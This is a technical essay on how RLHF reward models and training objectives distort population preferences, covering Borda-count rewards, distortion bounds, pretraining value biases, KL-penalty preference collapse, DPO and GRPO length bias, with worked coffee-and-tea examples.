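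Adding a third drink shows what can go wrong. Suppose 60% of people are coffee drinkers and 40% are tea drinkers, and everyone always chooses the drink they value more. The values in the first two columns are invented, and the rest are calculated from them.

| Answer | Value to coffee drinkers | Value to tea drinkers | Average value | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 60% | 1.24 |
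| Tea | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 70% | 1.55 |
| Iced tea | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 20% | 0 |

Coffee has more than twice the average value of tea, and 60% of people choose it over tea. Tea still gets the highest reward, because everyone chooses it over iced tea, while only 60% choose coffee over iced tea. The fitted model predicts that 42% of people would choose coffee over tea, compared with 60% in the labels. If the reference model suggests the three drinks equally often, the best policy at β = 0.25 suggests tea 77% of the time. Without iced tea in the comparisons, coffee would get the highest reward, so the ranking of coffee and tea depends on which other drinks the developers included.

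This error comes from the reward model, because the labels contain the right answer. More comparisons would not remove it, and neither would a larger network, since the example already lets the rewards take any values. A model that stores a win rate for each pair, instead of a score for each answer, would avoid the error because it would record that coffee beats tea.

### Labels without strength of preference

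Siththaranjan and colleagues give another example, in which a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. This helps the majority slightly and hurts the poorer students a lot. No model of pairwise win rates would help, because the labels, though all accurate, record only which answer each person preferred and not how much the difference mattered to them.

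Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited data, no deterministic method can always use comparisons of this kind to recover the ranking of answers by average utility, which is how much an answer is worth to people on average. The fitted ranking is right in some cases, such as when people's utilities vary randomly around the average, following the same bell curve for every answer. It goes wrong when some answers divide people more than others. In one simulation, the answers had average utilities from 0 to 1, and those above 0.8 were worth either double their average or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count. The best answer, with an average utility of 1, has a Borda count of 0.55, the same as an answer with an average utility of 0.45.

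*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that, under simplifying assumptions about the data, the standard fit produces a reward that is a weighted average of individual utilities, in which a person's weight is the average variance of their choices. Someone who chooses each side half the time has a variance of 0.25, while someone who picks the same side 99% of the time has a variance of 0.01, so the people with the strongest preferences get the least weight. If 70% of people value an answer at 1 point more than the alternative and 30% value it at 10 points less, the average difference is −2.3 points, but the answer wins 51% of comparisons and so gets the higher reward.

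They propose changing the loss to count contradicted labels, regardless of the model's confidence. If people's departures from the average are symmetric, this recovers the ranking by average utility. In a test on simulated users modelled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It would also put coffee first among the three drinks. It would not help with the asymmetric 70 to 30 split, because the answer that a minority strongly dislikes still wins 51% of the time.

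Average utility is also open to dispute as a target. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous, since the people who care most are not always right. A method that weighted preferences by intensity would also give raters a reason to exaggerate, although Borda counts already give them a reason to misreport.

Raters' instructions can be a hidden context too. In one part of Anthropic's public comparison data, raters chose the more helpful answer, and in another they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The harmlessness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, the helpfulness model for 52.4%, and the combined model for 25.1%. They also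 trained a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, which is wide where the labels conflict. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range lowered the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard combined model.

### How much utility is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage as distortion, the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the trained one. A distortion of 2 means that training delivers half of what was possible. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the person chooses $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(a)-u(b)))$, where κ measures how reliably choices follow utilities. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

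$$D = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

If people choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99% of the time, κ is about 4.6 and $D$ is 2.34.

The proof constructs a population whose comparisons give no information about which answer is best. Suppose 2.3% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. With κ at 4.6, the strong preferences of the few exactly offset the faint preferences of the many, so both answers in any comparison are equally likely to win. The special answer has 2.34 times the average utility of any other, but even a learner with unlimited labels cannot identify it. The absolute loss is tiny, since choosing another answer gives an average utility of 0.010 instead of 0.023 on a scale that runs to 1. Distortion is a ratio, so it can be large even when the average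 loss is small.

This part of the loss comes from the format of the data, not the reward model. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show that the limit holds at every sample size, even for a learner that chooses which pairs to show. Asking more people doesn't help, but asking each person many questions could if developers record who gave which answer. Enough comparisons from one person reveal that person's utilities up to a constant.

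The reward model's own contribution is whatever standard RLHF loses beyond $D$. Nash learning from human feedback reaches $D$ exactly. It uses win rates between answers to look for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat more than half the time. RLHF can do worse. Without a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model, its worst case is somewhere above 2.34 and at most 5.5 for the same κ. With a limit, the worst case grows exponentially in κ.

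The exponential case requires an answer that appears in most of the comparisons but that the reference model almost never writes. The reward model then fits mainly that answer's comparisons, at the expense of the rare comparison between two other answers, and may rank those two in the wrong order. Because the policy can't move far from the reference model, it can't switch to the frequently compared answer and is left with the two that the reward model has misranked.

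Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that this mismatch alone causes the exponential loss. (Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.) They analyse a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. In a representative setting, its distortion grows roughly as κ times $B$. Here $B$ bounds the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency in the reference model's output. When the two distributions match, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. InstructGPT's labellers ranked the model's own answers, which should keep the mismatch small. Developers who reuse public comparisons of other models' answers risk a larger mismatch.

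Losses on real preferences look much smaller than the worst cases. Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people and simulated one comparison per person. They divided the raters into six overlapping groups, by characteristics such as age and expertise, and measured distortion for the group that fared worst. Under Nash learning, it averaged 1.28, so the best fixed mix of coffees for that group would have given it 28% more utility. A policy that could serve different groups different mixes lowered the figure to 1.08. Serving all four coffees equally often, with no training, scored 1.12. This was better than Nash learning, which raised average utility overall but reduced it for several groups. The experiment did not include a standard reward model, and it kept every policy fairly close to an even mix, which limits how badly any method could do.

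### Leanings inherited from pretraining

Where the labels don't determine the reward, the starting model can influence it. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of them about the worst thing, and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They summarised the scores using psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value, agency (success, freedom, ability) and communion (love, family, friendship).

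Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which the researchers call a medium effect. Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

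The same split appears before any reward training, in the probabilities that both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma assign to these words. In all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" was relatively more probable under Llama and "Love" under Gemma. The gap generally widened with size, so using a larger model is unlikely to remove it.

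Public reward models differ in both their training data and the model they started from, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and trained both on the same comparisons with the same settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped closing. On a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two models close.

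That threshold may not carry over to other models. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's did, and 100,000 comparisons did not close their gap with either of the others. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team used a method designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training all the weights might erase more of the starting model's leanings.

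The experiment shows that identical labels can produce different rewards, which bias in the labels can't explain. It doesn't show which reward model is further from the labellers, because nobody asked them these questions. Ordinary comparisons also seldom require a choice between "love" and "freedom", so much of the disagreement may concern questions the labels don't settle, as with length and correctness in the first example. If so, comparisons that address those values directly would help, whereas switching to another starting model would only replace one set of leanings with another.

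Bias inherited from its starting model may also explain why the reward model that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained without any bold text still scored bold text slightly higher. If a reward model gives higher scores to the kind of text its starting model tends to write, and the policy comes from the same model family, the effect on the policy is the same as if raters preferred familiar text.

### A preference for stated confidence

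Reward models also give higher scores to answers that express more confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a public test of reward models, and added an instruction to state confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. They made two copies of each answer, one ending with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with one from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the more confident copy, whether the answer had originally won its comparison, where high confidence may be appropriate, or lost it. The models were much worse at picking the better answer when it carried the low confidence score and the worse answer carried the high one.

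The trained policies show a matching pattern. On common-sense multiple-choice questions, models trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high confidence scores, while the same models' scores were more widely spread before preference training.

Raters probably did not teach this preference directly, because preference datasets rarely contain prompts that ask for a confidence score. They may have taught it indirectly, if better answers also tend to sound more confident. A reward model that learned this pattern from accurate labels would extend it to a numerical score at the end of an answer, a case the labels didn't cover. The preference could also come from the starting model, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

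Whatever the origin of the bias, targeted data changed the behaviour. Leng and colleagues continued training a reward model on copies of existing answers, with labels that favoured the high-confidence copy of each winning answer and the low-confidence copy of each losing one. Afterwards the model scored the less confident copy of losing answers higher, and its ability to rank ordinary answers hardly changed. The method required no extra parameters, new architecture or new human labels. The labels are rough, however, because an answer can lose a comparison and still be correct, so a reward model trained this way will penalise justified confidence in some answers.

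## The view that the objective distorts even a perfect reward

Suppose the reward model has none of these faults, and the reward gap between coffee and tea is exactly 0.85, as it should be when people choose coffee 70% of the time. Training can still produce a policy that suggests coffee 95% of the time, or only 21%, depending on how often the reference model suggested it. Xiao and colleagues made this argument in May 2024 and attributed the problem to the objective itself. Their paper was later published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, according to the University of Pennsylvania, where several of the team work.

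### Deriving the best policy

The formula for the best policy comes from rewriting the objective. For a single prompt, the reward and the penalty are both averages over the policy's answers, so they fit inside one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big]$$

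The last denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1 over all answers. It adds up to some other number, $Z$, and dividing by $Z$ gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. The result assumes that the network can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the optimum.

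With two answers, $Z$ cancels and only the odds matter:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

At β = 1, the last factor for coffee against tea is 70/30, or 7 to 3. A reference model that suggests coffee 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and multiplying the two gives odds of 21 to 1.

| Coffee's share in the reference model | Coffee's share after training, β = 1 | Coffee's share after training, β = 0.1 |
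|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 99.998% |
| 50% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 21% | 99.8% |

Only the even reference model at β = 1 reproduces the population's split. When the reference model suggests coffee 10% of the time, the policy mostly suggests tea, although most people chose coffee. Raters who like familiar text would increase this bias toward tea, but it occurs even without them.

Lowering β to 0.1 raises the labels' odds to the tenth power, which turns 7 to 3 into about 4,800 to 1. That outweighs a 9 to 1 lean in the reference model. But the trained model then suggests tea at most twice in a thousand times, even though 30% of people choose it.

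No single β fixes this. A β of about 0.28 happens to give 70% if the reference model starts at 10% coffee, but if it starts at 90%, any positive β leaves coffee above 90%. The university's announcement describes the bias as favouring majority opinions, which is accurate when β is small. When β is near 1, the policy leans towards whatever the reference model already favoured, including a minority view.

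Xiao and colleagues concede that β can help when the reward model is badly calibrated, since a higher β offsets exaggerated reward gaps.

### Preference collapse

The extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, occurs when the reference model gives nearly all its probability to one of two answers. If the reference model's odds are 99 to 1 against coffee and β = 1, the trained model chooses coffee 2.3% of the time. An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward.

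To see how often this might happen, they sampled two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open models from Meta, and calculated how the reference model divided its probability between the two answers. The shares clustered near 0% and 100%, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread.

They suspect that answer length is responsible. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each token has a probability of one in five, adding ten tokens makes the answer about ten million times less probable.

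This explanation weakens the evidence for a loss of minority opinions. Two answers that both recommend coffee would also look like a collapse if one were ten tokens longer. The restaurant chain in the earlier example needs the total probability of all answers that recommend the vegan dish, and pairs of sampled answers can't provide that total. If every wording of a recommendation earns the same reward, the formula also applies to these totals, so the distortion can affect opinions too. Its size depends on how strongly the reference model favors one opinion over another, which these measurements don't isolate.

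Swapping the KL penalty for another measure of distance doesn't remove the problem. KL belongs to a family called f-divergences, which average some function of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the reference model's answers. For the usual members of this family, the best policy has the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; g\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $g$ is an increasing function that depends on the divergence, and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reference probability is still a factor.

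One alternative is the forward KL, which averages $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi)$ over the reference model's answers. (The standard penalty is called the reverse KL.) *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives its optimum as $\beta\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/(\Lambda - r)$, with Λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. At β = 1, this gives coffee 94% when the reference model starts at 90%, and 27% when it starts at 10%. An even reference model gives 68%, so the forward KL is wrong even in the case that the standard penalty gets right. It can sometimes escape total collapse, though, because it can give probability to an answer that the reference model never writes, if no other answer has a higher reward.

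### Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus

Xiao and colleagues looked for a term $R(\pi)$ to put in place of the KL penalty, such that the best policy would match the reward model's preferences exactly, with $\pi(y\mid x) \propto e^{r(x,y)}$. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective, so $r + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi)$ must be the same for every answer. Under the desired policy, $r$ equals $\log\pi$ plus a constant. Substituting this gives

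$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big] = -\log\pi + \text{constant} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R(\pi) = -\log\pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The terms with $C_1$ and $C_2$ contribute the same amount for every policy, so only $-\log\pi$ matters. Its average over the policy's answers is the entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The new objective is therefore the average reward plus the entropy. Reinforcement learning researchers had long used entropy bonuses with an adjustable weight, but matching preferences requires a weight of exactly 1. For the two drinks, the policy now suggests coffee 70% of the time, regardless of the reference model.

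The method works badly on real text. It is equivalent to the standard objective with β = 1 and a reference model that assigns every string of tokens the same probability. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. If each gibberish string's reward were 50 points lower than a sensible answer's, its weight would be divided by about $10^{22}$, but together these strings would still far outweigh the sensible answers.

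The experiments support this. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and a perplexity of 7 is equivalent to choosing evenly among seven tokens at each step. OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of 2,344 with the entropy bonus, compared with about 7 with the KL penalty. Llama-2-7B did better, at 7.15 with the entropy bonus and 5.48 with the KL penalty, but one of its samples repeated the word "thank" hundreds of times.

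The same problem occurs in a milder form with sensible text. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to recommend coffee and 10 ways to recommend tea, and each wording earns its drink's reward. A policy that matches people's preferences between any two sentences would then recommend coffee 99.6% of the time, which badly misrepresents their preference between the drinks.

To keep the text fluent, Xiao and colleagues use the reference model as a filter. Their conditional version subtracts the following from the reward:

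$$\begin{cases}\log\pi(y\mid x) & \text{if } \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\ge\alpha\\[4pt] \log\dfrac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} & \text{if } \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)<\alpha\end{cases}$$

Answers whose probability is above a threshold α get the entropy bonus, and the others get the usual penalty. Among the answers above the threshold, the best policy provably matches the reward model's preferences. The experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which are far too high for whole answers. A 100-token answer would have a probability of only 0.6% even if each token had a 95% chance. Presumably the code applies the threshold to single tokens. If so, the proof doesn't carry over directly, because the reference probabilities of an answer's unlikely tokens would still affect the probability the policy gives that answer.

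### What the conditional version changed

The team trained both models on a public dataset of 112,000 comparisons. They measured success by the KL divergence between how the policy splits probability across the two answers in each pair and the split that the reward model predicts, with zero meaning a perfect match.

| Model and β | Penalty | Divergence from the reward model | Length in tokens | Perplexity | Entropy |
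|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | KL | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | conditional, α = 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | KL | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | conditional, α = 0.5 | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 1 | KL | 1.17 | 89 | 6.64 | 1.84 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 1 | conditional, α = 0.5 | 0.89 | 241 | 6.78 | 1.57 |

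The headline improvements are 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT. The OPT figure comes from β = 0.1, and the experiments divide the reward by β before computing the target. A pair that the reward model splits 70 to 30 therefore becomes 99.98 to 0.02 in the target, so this setting barely tests whether training preserves minority preferences. At β = 1, OPT's improvement is 24%.

The remaining mismatch is also large. A policy would have a divergence of 1.57 if it always gave an answer that the reward model predicts only 21% of people would choose. Under the KL penalty, the equivalent figure is 11%.

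Answers more than doubled in length, probably because of the bonus. Every token with probability below 1 adds to $-\log\pi$, so longer answers get a larger bonus. The Llama results at β = 1 fit this explanation. Average length rises from 108 tokens with no bonus to 227, 254 and 256 as the threshold falls and more of the text qualifies for the bonus. The 256 looks like a length cap.

Entropy fell even though the method rewards it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that training concentrated on answers above the threshold. The reported values are too small to be totals for whole answers. If they are averages per token, total entropy rose with length even though tokens became more predictable on average. These metrics don't measure whether people prefer the new answers.

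### The reference model as a prior

On an older reading of the same formula, its purpose is to tilt the policy towards the reference model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the best policy has the form of Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with new evidence. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the trained policy approximates the posterior, the updated belief. With prior odds of 1 to 9 for coffee and evidence of 7 to 3, the posterior odds are 7 to 27, so on this reading 21% is the correct probability for coffee.

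Filtering gives the same result. Of 100 suggestions from the reference model, 10 are for coffee and 90 are for tea. A filter that keeps all the coffee suggestions and three in every seven tea suggestions leaves about 49, of which 10 are for coffee.

Korbak and colleagues also worry about collapse, but they see the KL penalty as the solution. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. They argue that nobody would want this even if the reward were perfect. The penalty preserves the original model's fluency and variety, and the gibberish produced with the plain entropy bonus supports their point about fluency. A reward model trained on comparisons between sensible answers has learned little about what makes text sensible.

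It is hard to decide what the prior is a belief about. Someone estimating how many people prefer coffee would let the evidence outweigh the prior as labels accumulated. In RLHF, a hundred labels and a million labels with the same 70 to 30 split give the same reward gap, and the policy suggests coffee 21% of the time in both cases. The posterior is therefore a reweighted version of the reference model's text, not an estimate of what the population prefers. That is a good reason to keep the reference model's grammar, but not its 9 to 1 lean towards tea, which may only reflect how often tea came up in its training data.

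The strength of the evidence is somewhat arbitrary too. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes how the first use of RLHF on language models set a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust β by up to 2% per update to reach it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers limited guidance on such settings. The lecture also shows a GRPO run with β = 0, in which the reward rose over about a million episodes. With no penalty, the reference model affects the result only as the starting point, and the formula for the best policy doesn't determine how much of that model's behavior remains after training.

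*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that even when a penalty is used, it often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL distance. The formula describes the endpoint of training, but real runs usually stop before reaching it. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the bias but object that the target is still wrong.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) still uses the Bayesian reading and repeats the proof for agents, with a whole sequence of steps in place of an answer. The same algebra also suggests a correction. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows, in a simple setting, that the standard objective reaches a desired distribution $p$ exactly if the reward is $\beta\log(p/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Reaching 70% coffee from a reference model at 10% requires a reward gap of 3.04 instead of 0.85. At β = 1, subtracting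 $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ from an ordinary reward turns the standard objective into preference matching. Training with the KL penalty can therefore still give a fair result, and the distortion comes from combining the penalty with a reward that isn't adjusted for the reference model.

### Questions with right answers

Matching proportions is a bad goal when one answer is correct. If 70% of people choose the right answer to a sum, a policy that matches them is wrong 30% of the time. Under the standard objective at β = 0.1, the policy would be right 99.98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues agree, and require matching only for prompts that depend on opinion or taste. But someone then has to sort the prompts, and many, such as requests for medical or financial advice, mix fact with preference.

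An experiment in training on mathematics gives the reply some support. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the reverse KL worked better than the forward KL for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and suggested that this was because the forward KL keeps more randomness than mathematical reasoning needs.

Variety still matters when several answers are right, such as when a problem has two valid proofs or a chemist wants many candidate molecules. GX-Chen and colleagues study this case using the equation for the odds between two answers.

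If two answers are equally common in the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the choice of β determines how much more probable the better one becomes. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, it becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as probable, so in practice the policy will never write the other. Even a perfect optimiser would produce this collapse, because it is already in the target.

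When β is low enough, a rare answer with a higher reward becomes more likely than a common one. In a simulation with rewards of 0.75 and 1, the crossover calculated from the equation was β = 0.132, and the trained policy did switch between 0.15 and 0.10. In the drinks example, where the reference model gives coffee a 10% probability, coffee becomes more likely than tea when β falls below 0.39.

When a checker marks answers right or wrong, correct answers usually receive equal rewards, and the objective leaves the odds between them unchanged at any β. If the reference model writes one valid proof 45% of the time, another 5% and wrong answers the rest, strong training ends near 90% and 10%. Both proofs become about twice as common, and the ratio between them stays at 9 to 1. Here the objective preserves an existing lack of variety rather than creating one. If training narrows the range of correct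 answers further, something else must be the cause, perhaps unequal rewards or the optimiser.

Two 2026 papers focus instead on the choice of divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* argues that ordinary policy training minimises a reverse KL, which is known for settling on one peak of a distribution, and *The Choice of Divergence* proposes other f-divergences as a remedy. GX-Chen and colleagues had already disputed the intuition that the reverse KL favours one peak. A language model is flexible enough to represent a target with two peaks, so perfectly minimising either the reverse or the forward KL recovers the whole target. The intuition does hold when a single bell curve is fitted to two peaks, since it settles on one under the reverse KL and spreads across both under the forward KL. The derivation in *Beyond Mode Collapse* partly supports GX-Chen and colleagues, because in the limit it considers,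 the target itself contains only the highest-reward answer.

Researchers also disagree about whether the KL penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that it does, because every answer with nonzero probability under the reference model still has nonzero probability after training. The proof is correct, but a probability of one in $10^{43}$ is too small to help much. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more accurate account. It attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward, and the penalty opposes that pressure without removing it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that each outcome's probability ends up proportional to its reward.

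GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. They set a reward threshold for good answers and use the good answer that the reference model writes most often as an anchor. Every other good answer gets the anchor's reward plus β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is than the anchor. This makes all good answers equally probable, and in their experiments it improved both quality and variety for language models and for models that generate molecules. If coffee and tea both count as good, though, the policy suggests each half the time. Equal probabilities are useful in a search for valid proofs, but here they hide the population's 70 to 30 preference, as a policy that always suggests coffee would.

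### What DPO inherits

DPO's loss comes from the same best policy, so DPO has the same tilt. For the two drinks, the DPO loss is lowest when

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(\text{coffee})}{\pi(\text{tea})} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{coffee})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{tea})}\right] = \log\frac{70}{30}$$

If the reference model suggests coffee 10% of the time and β = 1, the solution is again 21%. The loss has reached its minimum, yet the policy gives tea, the less popular answer, the higher probability. Developers could easily miss this because they often track the reward implied by the policy, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which here ranks coffee above tea by the correct 0.85.

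With few labels, DPO can also err in the opposite direction. If a pair has one label, or several that all agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens. Whatever the value of β, this pushes the probability of the rejected answer towards zero relative to the preferred one, so the outcome depends on when training ends and on what the model learns from other pairs. In RLHF, the KL penalty still limits the policy once the reward model has settled on a finite gap.

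Xiao and colleagues left a preference-matching version of DPO for future work. In theory, it requires only deleting both reference probabilities from the loss and setting β to 1, which puts the minimum at 70% coffee whatever the reference model's probabilities are. But the loss would then constrain only the odds between the answers in each pair, and nothing in it would keep the policy's text fluent.

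## The view that policy losses distort answer length

Training minimises a loss computed token by token on sampled answers. Some researchers argue that common versions of this loss favour certain answer lengths, even though length is not part of the reward. Most of their evidence comes from mathematics with verifiable rewards, where biased raters can't be the cause.

The argument began with DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that skipped the usual training on example answers. Its answers grew steadily longer during training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that a division in GRPO's formula may have caused some of this growth, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to reason.

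### A penalty spread over more tokens

For a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{S_1}{|y_1|}+\frac{S_2}{|y_2|}+\dots+\frac{S_G}{|y_G|}\right)$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$ and $S_i$ is the sum of PPO's clipped term over those tokens. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, $A_i$, so dividing by $|y_i|$ gives each token a weight of $A_i/|y_i|$. In the earlier example, two of eight attempts at a problem were correct. Suppose some of those attempts were 100 tokens long and others 1,000.

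| Answer | Advantage | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.58 | −0.0058 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.58 | −0.00058 |
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1.73 | +0.0173 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1.73 | +0.00173 |

Each token of the long wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty, so training discourages long mistakes less than short ones. Among correct answers, training favors the short one, because each of its tokens gets ten times the encouragement.

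The exact gradient contains no such division. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[A(y)\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

If a policy could adjust the probability of each whole answer separately, this gradient would leave the odds between two equally likely wrong answers unchanged, since they earn the same reward. GRPO pushes the short one down ten times as hard, and probability moves to the long one. (Using the group's mean as a baseline is harmless. The mean includes the answer being scored, but that only multiplies the gradient by a constant, 7/8 for a group of eight.)

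### The same averaging in PPO code

PPO's published formula also sums over tokens, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined (trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) divide by answer length. The practice is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every training example fills a context of the same size, so dividing by length just divides by a constant.

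The corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides the loss by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by the answer's length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes how much each question counts.

The comparison of GRPO and Dr. GRPO used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, trained on competition mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under both methods, answers lengthened as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept lengthening after the reward had begun to level off, while under Dr. GRPO the growth slowed. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO, and its wrong answers were much shorter. A version of Llama 3.2 3B with extra mathematical pretraining gave a similar result.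 Its accuracy and answer length rose together under GRPO, which could easily be mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning, but Dr. GRPO removed much of the growth in length.

Wrong answers became shorter, as the formula predicts. But Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the effect came from removing the length division. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey of these methods, notes that the correction also makes gradient estimates noisier.

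### PPO and the setting λ

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, also blame the loss, but they start from how PPO spreads a final reward over the tokens that led to it. The change in the value model's prediction from one token to the next is an error signal δ, and at the last token the signal is the actual reward minus the latest prediction. Each token's advantage adds up the later errors, discounted by a setting λ between 0 and 1:

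$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

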